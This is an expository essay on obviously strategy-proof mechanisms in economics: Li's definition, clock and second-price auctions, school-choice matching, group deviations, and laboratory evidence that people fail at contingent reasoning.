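# Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms and agents with limited reasoning

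## Why designers want honest play to be the best choice, and why that is not enough

Mechanism design is the branch of economics about writing rules for people who know things the designer does not. A seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a school district does not know which schools each family likes best. The outcome therefore has to depend on what people do or report, and some of them may gain by misreporting. A mechanism is strategy-proof when honest play is each participant's best choice whatever the others do. It is obviously strategy-proof when a participant can see this without comparing outcomes case by case. Economists have valued strategy-proofness for decades, but they began to ask for obvious strategy-proofness only recently, after much evidence that people misreport even where honesty is their best choice.

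Early theorists did not have to worry about whether participants understood a mechanism. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, recalls that Leonid Hurwicz pictured each agent at a console of dials whose settings together determined who traded what with whom. The dials were a metaphor for shopping, haggling and bidding in the economy at large. In the 1990s, economists started writing actual rules for auctions of radio spectrum and for the clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in their first jobs. Later they wrote rules for allocating school places, electricity and donated food. People now had to read the rules and decide what to do.

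### The basic terms

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into an outcome, such as who gets an item and what each pays. A participant's type is her private information, usually what each outcome is worth to her. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) represents a mechanism as a game tree, which gives the full order of moves and what each participant knows when she acts. The tree is supposed to contain the whole interaction, so nobody sends anyone money afterwards or, in Li's example, throws a brick through a rival's window.

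An information set consists of all the points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart when she has to move. For example, a bidder filling in a sealed bid cannot tell whether her rival has written $8 or $12, so both situations belong to the same information set. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action at every information set the player might reach.

Now write u(s, r) for her payoff when she follows plan s and the others follow plans r. Her plan s is a dominant strategy if

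u(s, r) ≥ u(s′, r) for every other plan s′ and every r.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if acting on one's true preferences is a dominant strategy for every participant, whatever her type. This means that, for each way the others might act, honest play gives her at least as high a payoff as any other plan. The comparison holds the others' behavior fixed. If the rules include a lottery, her payoff is the average over its draws. The definition allows ties, which are common because a small lie changes nothing in most cases.

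### Four procedures

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises and bidders choose whether to stay or quit. Those who quit cannot return, and the last bidder left wins and pays the price reached.

Deferred acceptance matches students to schools, or doctors to hospitals. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) describe the student-proposing version in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*. Each student submits a ranked list of schools, and each school has a priority order over students. First, every student proposes to her top school, and each school tentatively holds its highest-priority proposers up to its capacity and rejects the rest. In each later step, the rejected students propose to the next school on their lists, and each school chooses again from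 the students it is holding and the new proposers. When no school rejects anyone, the tentative places become final. A student loses nothing by first trying a school that is unlikely to admit her, because if her next choice fills up in the meantime, it will still drop a lower-priority student to make room for her. The procedure is strategy-proof for the students, but not for schools with preferences of their own.

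Serial dictatorship is the simplest of the four. Participants take turns, in a fixed or random order, and each picks from what is left. Almost anyone can see that they should take their favourite of the remaining items. In *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, Pycia and Troyan try to explain why the random-order form is so popular for allocating things without money.

### Why bidding one's value is dominant

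In a second-price auction, suppose a bidder values the item at $10, and let p be the highest rival bid, which she does not know. If she wins, she pays p and gains 10 − p; if she loses, she gains nothing. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does.

A bidder who bids either $10 or $12 wins and pays p if p is below $10, and loses if p is above $12. The two bids give different results only when p is between $10 and $12, where bidding $12 wins an item worth $10 at a price above $10. Similarly, bids of $10 and $8 give different results only when p is between $8 and $10, where bidding $8 misses a profitable purchase. (Exact ties change nothing important. At p = $10, for instance, winning and losing are both worth zero.) The same reasoning applies to any other bid, so no bid ever does better than $10, and for each alternative there is some p at which it does worse.

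Vickrey published this argument in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. He liked the ordinary open auction and arrived at the second-price rule by looking for a sealed-bid procedure "logically isomorphic" to it. In a clock auction, each bidder in effect chooses a price at which to quit, and the bidder with the highest quitting price wins and pays the second-highest. If bidders instead submit their quitting prices as sealed bids, the result is the second-price auction.

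The equivalence is exact when a clock bidder's plan is treated as a single cut-off price and values are private, meaning that each bidder knows what the item is worth to her. It can fail when part of the item's value is common to all bidders and there are more than two of them. EconPort, an online economics handbook, points out that a clock bidder then learns something about that value by watching others drop out, while a sealed bidder never gets that information.

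The general result that justifies this kind of translation is the revelation principle. Take any mechanism in which every participant has a dominant strategy. The designer can replace it with a questionnaire on which each participant reports her type, and then play the strategy that this type would have played in the original mechanism. If a participant lies, the designer plays another type's strategy for her. Her own type's strategy was dominant, so honesty is now dominant. Whatever a designer can achieve with dominant strategies in any game tree can therefore also be achieved by asking everyone for their preferences at once. A parallel version covers mechanisms in which each strategy is best only against the others' equilibrium play. Li credits the principle to work by Gibbard, by Dasgupta and co-authors, and by Myerson in the 1970s. It meant theorists could stop searching through game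 trees, but it also left them with no reason to prefer a clock auction to a sealed-bid one.

### What strategy-proofness is supposed to buy

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) collects impossibility theorems about what designers must give up to make a mechanism strategy-proof. For example, when a university allocates places on several courses to each student, the only mechanisms that are both strategy-proof and efficient are dictatorships, which do badly on fairness. Designers have wanted strategy-proofness anyway, for reasons the paper also lists.

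Designers want honest play to be the best choice partly because it makes a mechanism robust. If honesty is best whatever others do, the outcome does not depend on what participants believe about each other, and the designer can predict it without knowing those beliefs. Honest play also saves participants effort. Vickrey observed that in an auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder must estimate what the others think the item is worth and how they will bid. The second-price rule makes such estimates "entirely superfluous", and he expected this to attract more bidders. Li adds that participants do not need to spend money spying on rivals. Azevedo and Budish also mention that policy makers get a record of what people really want, such as which schools families prefer.

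Another reason is fairness, which was decisive in Boston. Until 2005, each of the city's schools admitted students who had ranked it first before considering those who had ranked it second. A family that ranked a very popular school second therefore wasted that choice, because the school would already be full. An organised group of parents in the West Zone knew this and advised its members accordingly, but other families did not know. Among 15,135 students, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found 2,910 (19%) whose top two choices were both schools with more first-choice applicants than seats. Of these students, 782 ended up with no assignment, and 63 of the 782 would have got a school on their list if they had only deleted their second choice. This small number is a minimum, because it counts only the harm from one mistake that a researcher can identify without knowing a family's true preferences.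 *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) quotes the school system's planning team, which recommended a strategy-proof algorithm because it "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all.

All of these benefits depend on participants recognising that honesty is their dominant strategy, or at least acting as if they did. A bidder who thinks she needs to guess her rivals' bids in a second-price auction will base her own bid on those guesses, so the result will depend on her beliefs about them. She will also keep paying for information about her rivals because she thinks it is useful. If participants misreport their preferences in futile attempts to gain an advantage, their reports are a poor guide to policy. Fairness can suffer too, because a family that misreports its preferences under deferred acceptance can lose a school place it would have got by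 being honest. A strategy-proof rule can therefore still disadvantage people who don't understand that honesty is their best strategy.

Designers do tell participants that honest play is their best choice, but participants have some reason to doubt them. The National Resident Matching Program, which runs the American medical clearinghouse, once told students that its algorithm made honest ranking their best choice. At the time it was using the hospital-proposing version of deferred acceptance, under which honest ranking is not always best for students. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auction. Li thinks both were honest errors, which suggests that even a sincere designer's assurance can be wrong.

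### How people actually play

In most real auctions nobody can check whether a bid is honest, because nobody else knows the bidder's value. Laboratory experimenters solve this by assigning the values. A subject is told that the prize is worth, say, $20 to her, and if she wins she receives $20 minus the price. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) used this method to compare auction formats. "Affiliated" means that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. Each bidder still knew her own value exactly, so bidding it remained a dominant strategy. Each subject played one format 30 times. By Li's account, the price equaled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76% of the clock auctions but in at most 20% of the sealed-bid second-price auctions, where prices were too high and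 remained so to the end.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, looked more closely at the sealed-bid errors. Their subjects were MBA students and advanced economics majors in Houston, a group one would not expect to find this hard. With five bidders, 67% of second-price bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% were within five cents of it; with ten bidders, the figures were 58% and 32.5%. Bidders seemed to add a roughly fixed markup to the value they drew.

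Experience did little to reduce overbidding, and Kagel and Levin offer a plausible reason. With five bidders, the winner of a second-price auction lost money only about a quarter of the time, so overbidding often seemed to work. Only 2 of 21 subjects settled into exactly the dominant strategy for the last five or more rounds. A later re-analysis of the same data, *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, found that overbidding stayed just as frequent while the size of the overbids became more uniform, as subjects learned to bid like one another. In a clock auction, by contrast, anyone who stays in above her value and wins is certain to lose money, and bidders stop doing it after a few rounds. This difference also counts against the idea that people overbid because they enjoy winning, since they would have to enjoy it much more when the bids are sealed.

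Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the Clock*, describe overbidding in second-price auctions as a robust finding. Still, it may be limited to the laboratory, and people might take more care when a career is at stake.

The residency match is a useful test of whether people report their preferences honestly, because the stakes are high and advice is plentiful. Since 1998 the match has used a student-proposing algorithm that is strategy-proof for practical purposes. Based on simulations, an estimated 0 to 9 applicants a year, out of 20,000 or more, could have gained by misreporting. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools just after they had submitted their rankings. Of the 561 whose answers he analysed, 17% said their list was not their true order of preference.

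The 17% figure overstates the confusion. Most of these students gave "other" reasons, often a partner's job or a family tie to some city, and a student who ranks hospitals with her family in mind is still reporting her preferences truthfully in the economist's sense. The 5% who said they had ordered the list strategically are better evidence of confusion. But the true share may well be higher, since students who have heard repeatedly that they should be honest may not like to admit that they weren't. Strategic misreporting was also somewhat more common among students with weaker academic records, which is a problem for the fairness argument.

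Researchers have also observed misreporting directly, without relying on students' accounts of themselves. Li reports a follow-up experiment in which recent participants in the match played the same algorithm for money, and 23% of them misreported. There is also evidence from the field. Israel's match for graduate psychology offers places on the same study track with and without funding, and Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found in *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* that some applicants ranked the unfunded place above the funded one, which is hard to explain as a true preference. Researchers have found the same thing in Hungarian university admissions, with thousands of euros at stake.

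### The kind of limit at issue

"Bounded rationality" is used here in a narrow sense that comes from Li's 2017 paper. It means that the participant cannot do contingent reasoning, so she cannot compare two choices separately in each possible case of what others may do. The term can also mean other things, including slow arithmetic, poor memory and carelessness.

Such a bidder may understand the second-price rules well. She knows that a bid of $10 will either win at some price up to $10 or win nothing, and that a bid of $11 will either win at some price up to $11 or win nothing. But she cannot compare the two bids case by case, so she does not see that whenever $11 would win at a price of $8, a bid of $10 would have won at $8 too. She sees that $11 might get her the item cheaply and that $10 might leave her with nothing, so bidding a little extra looks like a sensible way to improve her chances.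 The proof given earlier does not help her, because it splits p into ranges and compares the bids within each range, which is the step she cannot take.

Suppose the same bidder is in a clock auction and the price has reached $7. She gets zero if she quits now and at least zero if she stays and plans to quit at $10. She can see that staying is right without considering what anyone else will do. Li's definition of an obviously dominant strategy extends this comparison to any game tree.

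## What makes a dominant strategy obvious

The bidder facing a price of $7 could decide by comparing the least she might get by continuing to bid honestly with the most she might get by quitting. Li's definition specifies where in a game tree a participant should make this comparison and which outcomes she should count.

### The definition

Let s be a participant's honest plan and s′ some other plan. An information set I is an earliest point of departure for s and s′ if the plans prescribe different actions at I and play can reach I under each plan. Li assumes that players remember their own moves, so the two plans must prescribe the same action at each of her earlier decisions on the way to I.

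The condition about reaching I excludes differences at points that one of the strategies never reaches. A strategy is a complete plan, so "quit at $6" must also specify an action at $8, even though a bidder who follows it will have left the auction by then. This strategy and "quit at $10" first differ at $6, so what they prescribe at $8 is irrelevant to the comparison. Two strategies can have several earliest points of departure, because the other players' moves may take the bidder down different branches of the game tree.

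Write α(s, s′) for the set of earliest points of departure. The plan s is an obviously dominant strategy if, for every other plan s′ and every I in α(s, s′),

sup u(h, s′, r, d) ≤ inf u(h, s, r, d).

Here h is a point in the tree that belongs to I, r is the others' plans, and d is the outcome of every chance move, such as a coin toss or a shuffle. Given her type, u(h, s, r, d) is her payoff when play starts at h and continues according to s, r and d. The supremum, "sup", is the highest payoff that the deviation s′ can bring over all possible h, r and d, and the infimum, "inf", is the lowest payoff that s can bring. Where no highest or lowest payoff exists, they are the limits that payoffs approach. From the point where the plans diverge, the best possible payoff from deviating is therefore no higher than the worst possible payoff from honesty. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, or OSP,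 if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy for every type.

In the formula for ordinary dominance, the same r appears on both sides. Here each side has its own r, so the condition compares her worst possible payoff from honesty with her best possible payoff from deviating. This condition is stricter, so every obviously dominant strategy is also dominant. Suppose the others' plans and the chance moves are fixed. Then s and s′ either lead to the same outcome or diverge at some point. If they diverge, her payoff from s is at least the infimum, which is at least the supremum, which is at least her payoff from s′.

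The worst case of staying in a clock auction at $6 depends on what other bidders might do, but it assumes that the bidder herself will keep to her plan and quit at $10. It excludes the possibility that she gets carried away and pays $50.

### Three worked examples

To avoid ties, Li models a clock auction as a procedure that goes round the remaining bidders in a fixed order, and each either raises her bid by a dollar or quits for good. Suppose a bidder values the item at $10 and the price is $6. Any plan that departs from honesty at $6 quits there and gains her nothing. If she stays and plans to quit at $10, she may win at a price between $6 and $10 and gain between $0 and $4, or she may end up without the item. Her worst case from staying is a gain of zero, which is no worse than her best case from quitting, as obvious dominance requires.

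A bidder who values the item at $10 would normally have quit before the price reached $12 if she were playing honestly. If she is still in at $12, she departed from honest play at $10, so the comparison belongs there, where quitting pays zero and staying pays at most zero. But if the auction opens at $12, or the price jumps from $9 straight to $12, she can first depart from honest play at $12. Quitting then pays zero for certain. Staying either wins the item at a loss of $2 or more or wins nothing, so the best case of deviating is again zero, and the inequality is again 0 ≤ 0. At both prices, quitting fixes her payoff, so only one side of the comparison is uncertain.

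In a second-price auction, a bidder makes only one decision, her bid, so any two strategies first differ there. Suppose she values the item at $10 and compares bidding $10 with bidding $11. If nobody else bids anything, a bid of $11 wins the item for free, and she gains $10. If a rival bids $50, a bid of $10 wins nothing. Honest bidding would be obviously dominant only if the best outcome from deviating, a gain of $10, were no better than the worst outcome from honesty, a gain of zero, so it is not obviously dominant.

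The obviousness test compares these two extremes even though they come from different rival bids, whereas the proof of dominance compares the two strategies against the same rival bids. The honest bid also fails the test against a bid of $9, which might win for free too. No sealed bid is obviously dominant for her, since every bid might lose and every alternative above zero might win for free. So the test alone does not explain why people in these auctions mostly bid too high rather than too low.

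The number of cases a bidder would have to check also makes no difference to whether a strategy is obviously dominant. In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) considers an auction with whole-dollar bids from $0 to $7 and no sale if the highest bids tie. A bidder who values the item at $3.50 should bid $4. Bidding $7 instead would change her payoff in three cases, when the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. Bidding $5 instead would change it in only one case. But $4 fails the obviousness test against both alternatives, because either of them might win at a price of zero.

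The definition requires the worst case of honesty to be at least as good as the best case of lying, and the clock and the sealed bid differ only under this comparison. If it compared worst case with worst case, the sealed bid would pass too. A bidder who values the item at $10 gets at worst zero by bidding $10, while a bid of $11 might win at $10.90 and lose her 90 cents. Comparing worst with worst and best with best belongs to a different concept, the "obvious manipulations" of Troyan and Morrill. Zhang explains that these are lies a participant can see to be profitable from those two comparisons.

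Suppose four people use serial dictatorship to divide four prizes worth $1.25, $1.00, $0.50 and $0.25 to whoever gets them. If they choose in turn, a participant might find only the $1.00 and $0.25 prizes left. Choosing honestly gives her $1.00 for certain, and the most she can get by deviating is $0.25, so honest choice passes the test. Each possible set of remaining prizes is a separate information set, and the same argument works at all of them because her pick determines what she gets.

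Suppose instead that everyone submits a ranked list, and an administrator goes through the participants in order, giving each the highest prize on her list that is still available. Our participant does not know her place in the order. If she submits an honest list, she may come last and receive $0.25. If she swaps her top two prizes, she may receive $1.25, because someone ahead of her may take the $1.00 prize and leave the best one. The inequality would require 1.25 ≤ 0.25, so honest ranking is not obviously dominant, although it is still dominant. If she knew that she came first, an honest list would guarantee her $1.25 and pass the test. If she knew only that she came second, it would fail, because she might receive $1.00 with an honest list and $1.25 with the swap.

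"Obvious" is a technical term here, and it can apply to very hard decisions. Li gives the example of a multiple-choice mathematics quiz. Each question has a fixed right answer, so neither opponents nor chance can affect how well an answer turns out. Giving the right answers is therefore obviously dominant, even if hardly anyone can work them out.

### Why the order of moves matters

Game theorists often summarise a game as a table of everyone's payoffs for each combination of plans. Dominance depends only on this table. A clock auction in which bidders choose cut-off prices has the same table as a second-price auction, but only the clock auction is OSP. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, describe ordinary strategy-proofness as a property of the rule that turns preferences into outcomes, and obvious strategy-proofness as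 a property of the mechanism that carries out the rule. The same rule can be carried out by both OSP and non-OSP mechanisms.

The plan "quit at $6" shows how a dominant strategy stops being obvious when a designer replaces the clock with sealed bids. Once the clock has reached $6, a bidder who quits cannot win. If all her rivals had dropped out at the start, she would already have won. With sealed bids, the same plan becomes a bid of $6, which might win the item for nothing, so the best case of deviating rises from zero to $10.

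The standard revelation principle therefore fails for obvious strategy-proofness (OSP), because honesty is still dominant in the equivalent questionnaire but may no longer be obviously dominant. To find out whether a rule has an OSP form, a theorist has to look at game trees.

Li's pruning principle makes this search smaller. It applies to any tree that carries out a rule in obviously dominant strategies. The designer can delete every point that play never reaches when all participants follow those strategies, whatever their types and however the chance moves turn out. Li proves that the pruned tree carries out the same rule and that the strategies remain obviously dominant. For example, if nobody can value the item at more than $100, honest bidders never push the clock past $100, so the designer can remove all higher prices.

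Pruning preserves obvious strategy-proofness because it only removes possible outcomes, so it cannot improve the best case of deviating or worsen the worst case of honesty. After pruning, each remaining move is one that some honest type would make, so any deviation starts as an imitation of another type. To show that a rule has no OSP form, a theorist only has to rule out the pruned trees.

Bade and Gonczarowski narrow the search further by showing that any rule with an OSP form also has one in which participants move one at a time, everyone sees all earlier moves, and each move narrows down the mover's possible preferences. They call this a gradual revelation principle. The clock auction almost has this form, since staying at $6 reveals a value of at least $6. In the gradual form, a participant who can settle her own outcome does so in one move, which also reveals the rest of her preferences.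 In *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, Mackenzie proves a version for rules that involve randomness. An administrator first draws a game at random, and the participants then take turns making public announcements about their preferences.

At such a round table, honesty is obviously dominant whenever it is dominant, as Arribillaga, Massó and Neme point out in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* (2025), because others can react to a public announcement. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction call out their bids in turn, and the second plans to bid $50 if the first calls $10 and nothing if she calls $11. A first bidder who values the item at $10 then does better by calling $11, so honesty is no longer dominant. It is dominant with sealed bids only because rivals cannot react to a bid they have not seen. An obviously dominant strategy remains dominant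 even when others can react, because the worst outcome after an honest move is at least as good as the best outcome after a dishonest one.

### Chance moves

Ordinary dominance averages over lotteries but not over what opponents might do. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder's best bid depends on how her rivals are likely to bid. Li notes that if the rivals are replaced with random draws that have the same distribution as their equilibrium bids, her own equilibrium bid becomes a dominant strategy, although she has no less to work out than before.

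Obvious dominance treats chance moves like opponents' moves. Suppose someone who cares only about her average payoff can take $4 for certain or toss a fair coin for $10 or nothing. Choosing the toss is dominant because it is worth $5 on average. It is not obviously dominant, because its worst case is zero and the alternative pays $4. Taking the $4 is not obviously dominant either, since the toss might pay $10. Probabilities do not matter here, so the toss would still not be obviously dominant if the chance of getting nothing were one in a million. Even a branch with probability zero counts unless the theorist excludes such branches by assumption. Li's results do not need that assumption.

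This strict treatment still allows randomness that is resolved before a participant chooses. In serial dictatorship with a random order, a participant learns that it is her turn before she picks, and no later draw can change what she gets. Pycia and Troyan's *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* also covers a version that draws one name at a time instead of the whole order at the start. The same argument applies because each draw still comes before the pick. Li also allows a designer to end the mechanism with a public lottery that everyone can verify. The designer can treat the whole lottery as a single outcome, which participants evaluate by its average.

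### Groups that deviate together

Although obvious strategy-proofness is a condition about individuals, it also gives some protection against collusion. Li proves that every OSP mechanism is weakly group-strategy-proof, meaning that no coalition can make all its members strictly better off by departing from honest play, whatever the participants' types, the outsiders' plans and the chance moves.

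In an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no coalition can deviate together in a way that makes every member strictly better off. To prove this, suppose that some coalition could, and hold the outsiders' plans and the chance moves fixed. When the coalition deviates, some member is the first to depart from her honest plan. Until then everyone has moved as they would have under honesty, so honest play would have reached the same point. From there, deviating can lead to the coalition's outcome, and honesty can lead to the outcome she would have had if the whole coalition had been honest. She strictly prefers the coalition's outcome, so the best case of deviating is better than the worst case of honesty. Her honest strategy is therefore not obviously dominant.

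The argument works because the obviousness test lets the others behave one way if she follows the strategy and another way if she deviates, so it already covers a change of plan by her partners. Ordinary dominance holds the others' behavior fixed, so a group may still gain by deviating together. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $4 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting is dominant, but both players would gain if they both cooperated. By Li's result, defecting therefore cannot be obviously dominant. A direct check confirms this, since cooperating might bring $3 and defecting might bring only $1.

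The theorem does not show that a clock auction can withstand a bidding ring that shares its profits, because Li's model excludes side payments. Suppose two bidders have values of $10 and $8. If the bidder with the lower value quits at once, her rival wins for almost nothing instead of paying about $8. She gains nothing, so this does not contradict the theorem. But if the winner gives her $3 afterwards, both are better off.

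Resistance to coalitions does not imply obviousness either. A second-price auction is weakly group-strategy-proof too. Only one bidder can win, so any coalition of two or more includes someone who doesn't get the item, and she cannot be strictly better off than if she had bid honestly. Li shows that some rules resist coalitions in this sense but have no OSP form, such as top trading cycles, in which three or more owners of indivisible goods swap them in rings.

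Weak group-strategy-proofness guarantees that no joint deviation benefits every member of a coalition, but the members might still be unable to see this. Arribillaga and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, group obvious strategy-proofness. Suppose a coalition is considering a joint deviation from its honest plans. For a given member, look at each point where her new plan first departs from her honest one, counting only points that play can reach when the coalition deviates. At each such point, the worst outcome the outsiders could give her if the coalition plays honestly from there must be at least as good as the best outcome they could give her if the coalition carries out its deviation.

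Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many outcomes, a rule is group obviously strategy-proof exactly when it is obviously strategy-proof, even though the group condition has to hold for every coalition and every joint plan. The same game tree and the same strategies satisfy both conditions, so the designer does not need a new mechanism.

The proof compares sets of possible outcomes. When a bidder applies the individual test at $6 on the clock, she considers everything the other bidders might do. If she and another bidder agree that he will quit at $7, fewer outcomes are possible under their joint deviation. Fewer are also possible under honesty when he is assumed to follow his honest plan. Each set of outcomes in the group test is therefore part of the corresponding set in the individual test. If every outcome of honesty is at least as good as every outcome of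 deviating in the larger sets, the same is true in the smaller ones.

The paper's informal description requires the comparison to hold for each member of the coalition, while its formal definition requires it for only one. The difference does not affect the result, because the argument about sets applies to each member separately. Li's theorem about coalitions then follows as a special case.

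## Which limited reasoners can recognise the strategy

The obviousness test compares outcomes from different cases. A bidder who can reason case by case should instead compare outcomes within each case. The test suits a bidder who knows which outcomes could follow each bid but not which of them occur in the same case, and Li formalises this idea as a theorem.

### Games that look the same to a player

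Li illustrates the theorem with two small games. A player prefers A to B, B to C, and C to D. She chooses L or R, and her opponent chooses l or r.

| Her move | Game 1, opponent plays l | Game 1, opponent plays r | Game 2, opponent plays l | Game 2, opponent plays r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | A | C | A | C |
| R | B | D | D | B |

L is dominant in Game 1, because A is better than B and C is better than D. It is not dominant in Game 2, because when the opponent plays r, R gives the player B and L gives her only C. But in both games L leads to A or C, and R leads to B or D. A player who knows only this cannot tell which game she is in, so she cannot tell whether L is dominant.

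To extend this to any game tree, Li defines a player's experience as the ordered list of information sets at which she has moved and the action she took at each. Two mechanisms are indistinguishable to her if her information sets and actions in one can be matched one-to-one with those in the other so that the same experiences are possible and the same outcomes can follow each experience. A player who cannot tell such mechanisms apart knows every outcome that each of her plans might bring from any point she might reach, but not how those outcomes depend on what the others do.

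By Li's theorem, a strategy is obviously dominant in a game exactly when it is dominant in every game that the player cannot distinguish from that game.

The first half of the proof starts with a strategy that fails the obviousness test. Then at some earliest point of departure, the best outcome from a deviation is better than the worst outcome from the strategy. Li constructs a look-alike game in which, for some behavior by the others, the player gets that worst outcome if she follows the strategy and that best outcome if she deviates, so the strategy is not dominant there. The second half starts with a strategy that is not dominant in some look-alike. Somewhere in that game, a deviation can lead to a better outcome than the strategy does. Both outcomes are also possible at the corresponding point in the true game, so the strategy fails the test there.

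Such a confusion might lead an agent to make the wrong bid. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Whatever she bids, a bidder either wins at a price no higher than her bid or loses and pays nothing, as in a second-price auction, so Li's agent cannot tell the two apart. But bidding above one's value can be profitable in a third-price auction. Suppose a bidder values the item at $10 and her rivals bid $11 and $4. A bid of $10 loses, while a bid of $12 wins at a price of $4 and gains her $6. In a second-price auction, the $12 bid would win at a price of $11, and she would lose $1.

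She would not confuse either of these with an auction in which the winner pays her own bid, because a bidder who wins that auction with a bid of $10 always pays $10. The theorem therefore covers only misunderstandings that leave the range of possible outcomes unchanged. It does not show that anyone makes them. People who overbid in the laboratory behave as they might if they had a third-price auction in mind, but they could have other reasons.

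Li also reads the theorem as a result about partial descriptions. A designer can tell a participant which questions she may face, which answers she may give, and what outcomes may follow, without saying how the outcome depends on everyone else. This description is enough to show that an obviously dominant strategy is dominant. Li gives the example of a 2017 auction in which the US government paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. The software that set the offers had to solve very hard problems about interference between stations, and most bidders could not have checked its calculations. They could still see that a station should quit once the offer fell below the value it placed on its rights.

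### Preferences that ignore the match between cases

Li's agent is confused about the rules. Zhang and Levin (2017), in *Bounded Rationality and Robust Mechanism Design*, arrive at the same strategies by changing the theory of preference instead. They start from subjective expected utility, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under this theory, a person assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each outcome, then chooses the option with the highest average utility.

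Economists derive this theory from a few axioms. One of them, monotonicity, requires a person to like option f at least as much as option g if f gives her at least as good an outcome in every state. To apply it, she has to compare the options state by state. Zhang and Levin replace monotonicity with a weaker axiom, which requires her to prefer f only if every possible outcome of f is at least as good as every possible outcome of g. They call the result an "obvious preference".

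From their axioms Zhang and Levin derive a formula for the value of an option:

V(f) = a(f) × (utility of f's best outcome) + (1 − a(f)) × (utility of f's worst outcome).

The weight a(f) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how optimistic she is about f. It can differ between options, so she may judge one bid by its best case and another by its worst. The formula uses no probabilities for the states, just as the obviousness test uses none for chance moves.

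*Partition Obvious Preference and Mechanisms Design* (Zhang and Levin, 2017), a talk on a more general version of the theory, gives a numerical example. Option A pays 20 in state 1 and 8 in state 2, while option B pays 25 and 13. B pays more in both states, so anyone who compares the options state by state must choose it. But someone with an obvious preference may choose A, because A's best payoff (20) is higher than B's worst (13). If A instead paid 13 and 8 while B paid 20 and 15, she would have to choose B, because B's worst payoff would be higher than A's best.

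Zhang and Levin prove that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when every agent with an obvious preference likes it at least as much as any deviation, at any information set she can reach. If the strategy is obviously dominant, this preference follows from their monotonicity axiom. If it is not, some deviation's best outcome is better than the strategy's worst, so an agent who is fully optimistic about the deviation (a = 1) and fully pessimistic about the strategy (a = 0) will deviate.

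The theory allows many kinds of behaviour, which limits what it can explain. A bidder with an obvious preference may bid above, below or at her value, depending on her weights. Zhang and Levin identify the strategies that all such people must agree on, but do not predict which mistakes the others will make.

### The sure-thing principle

Someone who checks that a sealed bid is dominant relies on what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a person would choose option f over option g if she knew that event A had happened, and both options give her the same result if A does not happen. She should then choose f even without knowing whether A will happen. For a bidder who values the item at $10 and compares bids of $10 and $12, A is the event that the highest rival bid lies between them.

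Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested whether people reason this way, using 1,164 subjects and five classic problems. One was a second-price auction, described in neutral language, against a computer that was equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50. The subject chose a whole-dollar bid from $1 to $8. Winning gave her $5.50 minus the price, and losing gave her $3. A win at $0.50 was worth $5, but a win at $4.50 was worth only $1, less than she got for losing, so she should have bid $4 or less.

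Esponda and Vespa presented this problem to some subjects in the ordinary way. They told each of the others what she would receive in the cases where her bid made no difference, then asked her to choose a bid for the remaining case, in which the computer bid $4.50. The two groups faced the same decision, because she still had to bid before learning the computer's bid. In the ordinary presentation, 32.3% of subjects bid too high, compared with 12.9% in the contingent one.

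Another problem was a vote. A jar held seven white balls and three black ones, and the computer drew one. Two computer voters voted white if the ball was white and split their votes if it was black. The subject earned $5 if the majority named the right color. Her vote could change the result only if the ball was black, so she should have voted black. In the ordinary presentation, 84.8% voted white, presumably because most balls were white. The contingent presentation reduced this to 46%.

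A separate group of 131 subjects faced both presentations of all five problems. In the auction, 19.9% chose differently under the two presentations, violating the sure-thing principle. In a problem about betting on an urn with unknown contents, 72.5% violated it. Almost all the changes in the auction were corrections. About 80% of the subjects who had overbid stopped when they saw the contingent presentation, and only about 2% of the others started. The urn problem was less clear-cut because some subjects who had been consistent became inconsistent.

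Esponda and Vespa also tested whether subjects made errors because they had not noticed when their choices mattered. For the vote and the urn problem, they told subjects when their choices mattered, without asking them to imagine being in that case. Errors did not fall by a statistically significant amount. They conclude that the main difficulty is imagining oneself in a situation that has not happened yet. This extra test had only 71 subjects, so it could have missed a modest effect.

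An earlier experiment by the same two economists, from 2014, compared imagining an event with seeing it. Cohen and Li (2022) describe its design in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*. A jar held ten balls, some red and some blue, and the subject knew how many were of each colour. Two computer voters saw which ball was drawn. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a known probability and otherwise red. The subject earned $2 if the majority vote matched the ball's colour. Her vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so she should always have voted blue.

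When everyone voted at the same time, only 22% of subjects voted this way consistently over 45 rounds without feedback. When subjects saw the computers' votes first, 76% voted blue whenever the computers had split. A subject who sees a split no longer has to consider what else might have happened, since voting blue is certain to win and voting red is certain to lose. Forty rounds of detailed feedback raised the share in the simultaneous version to 50%, still well below the 76% among subjects who saw the votes first.

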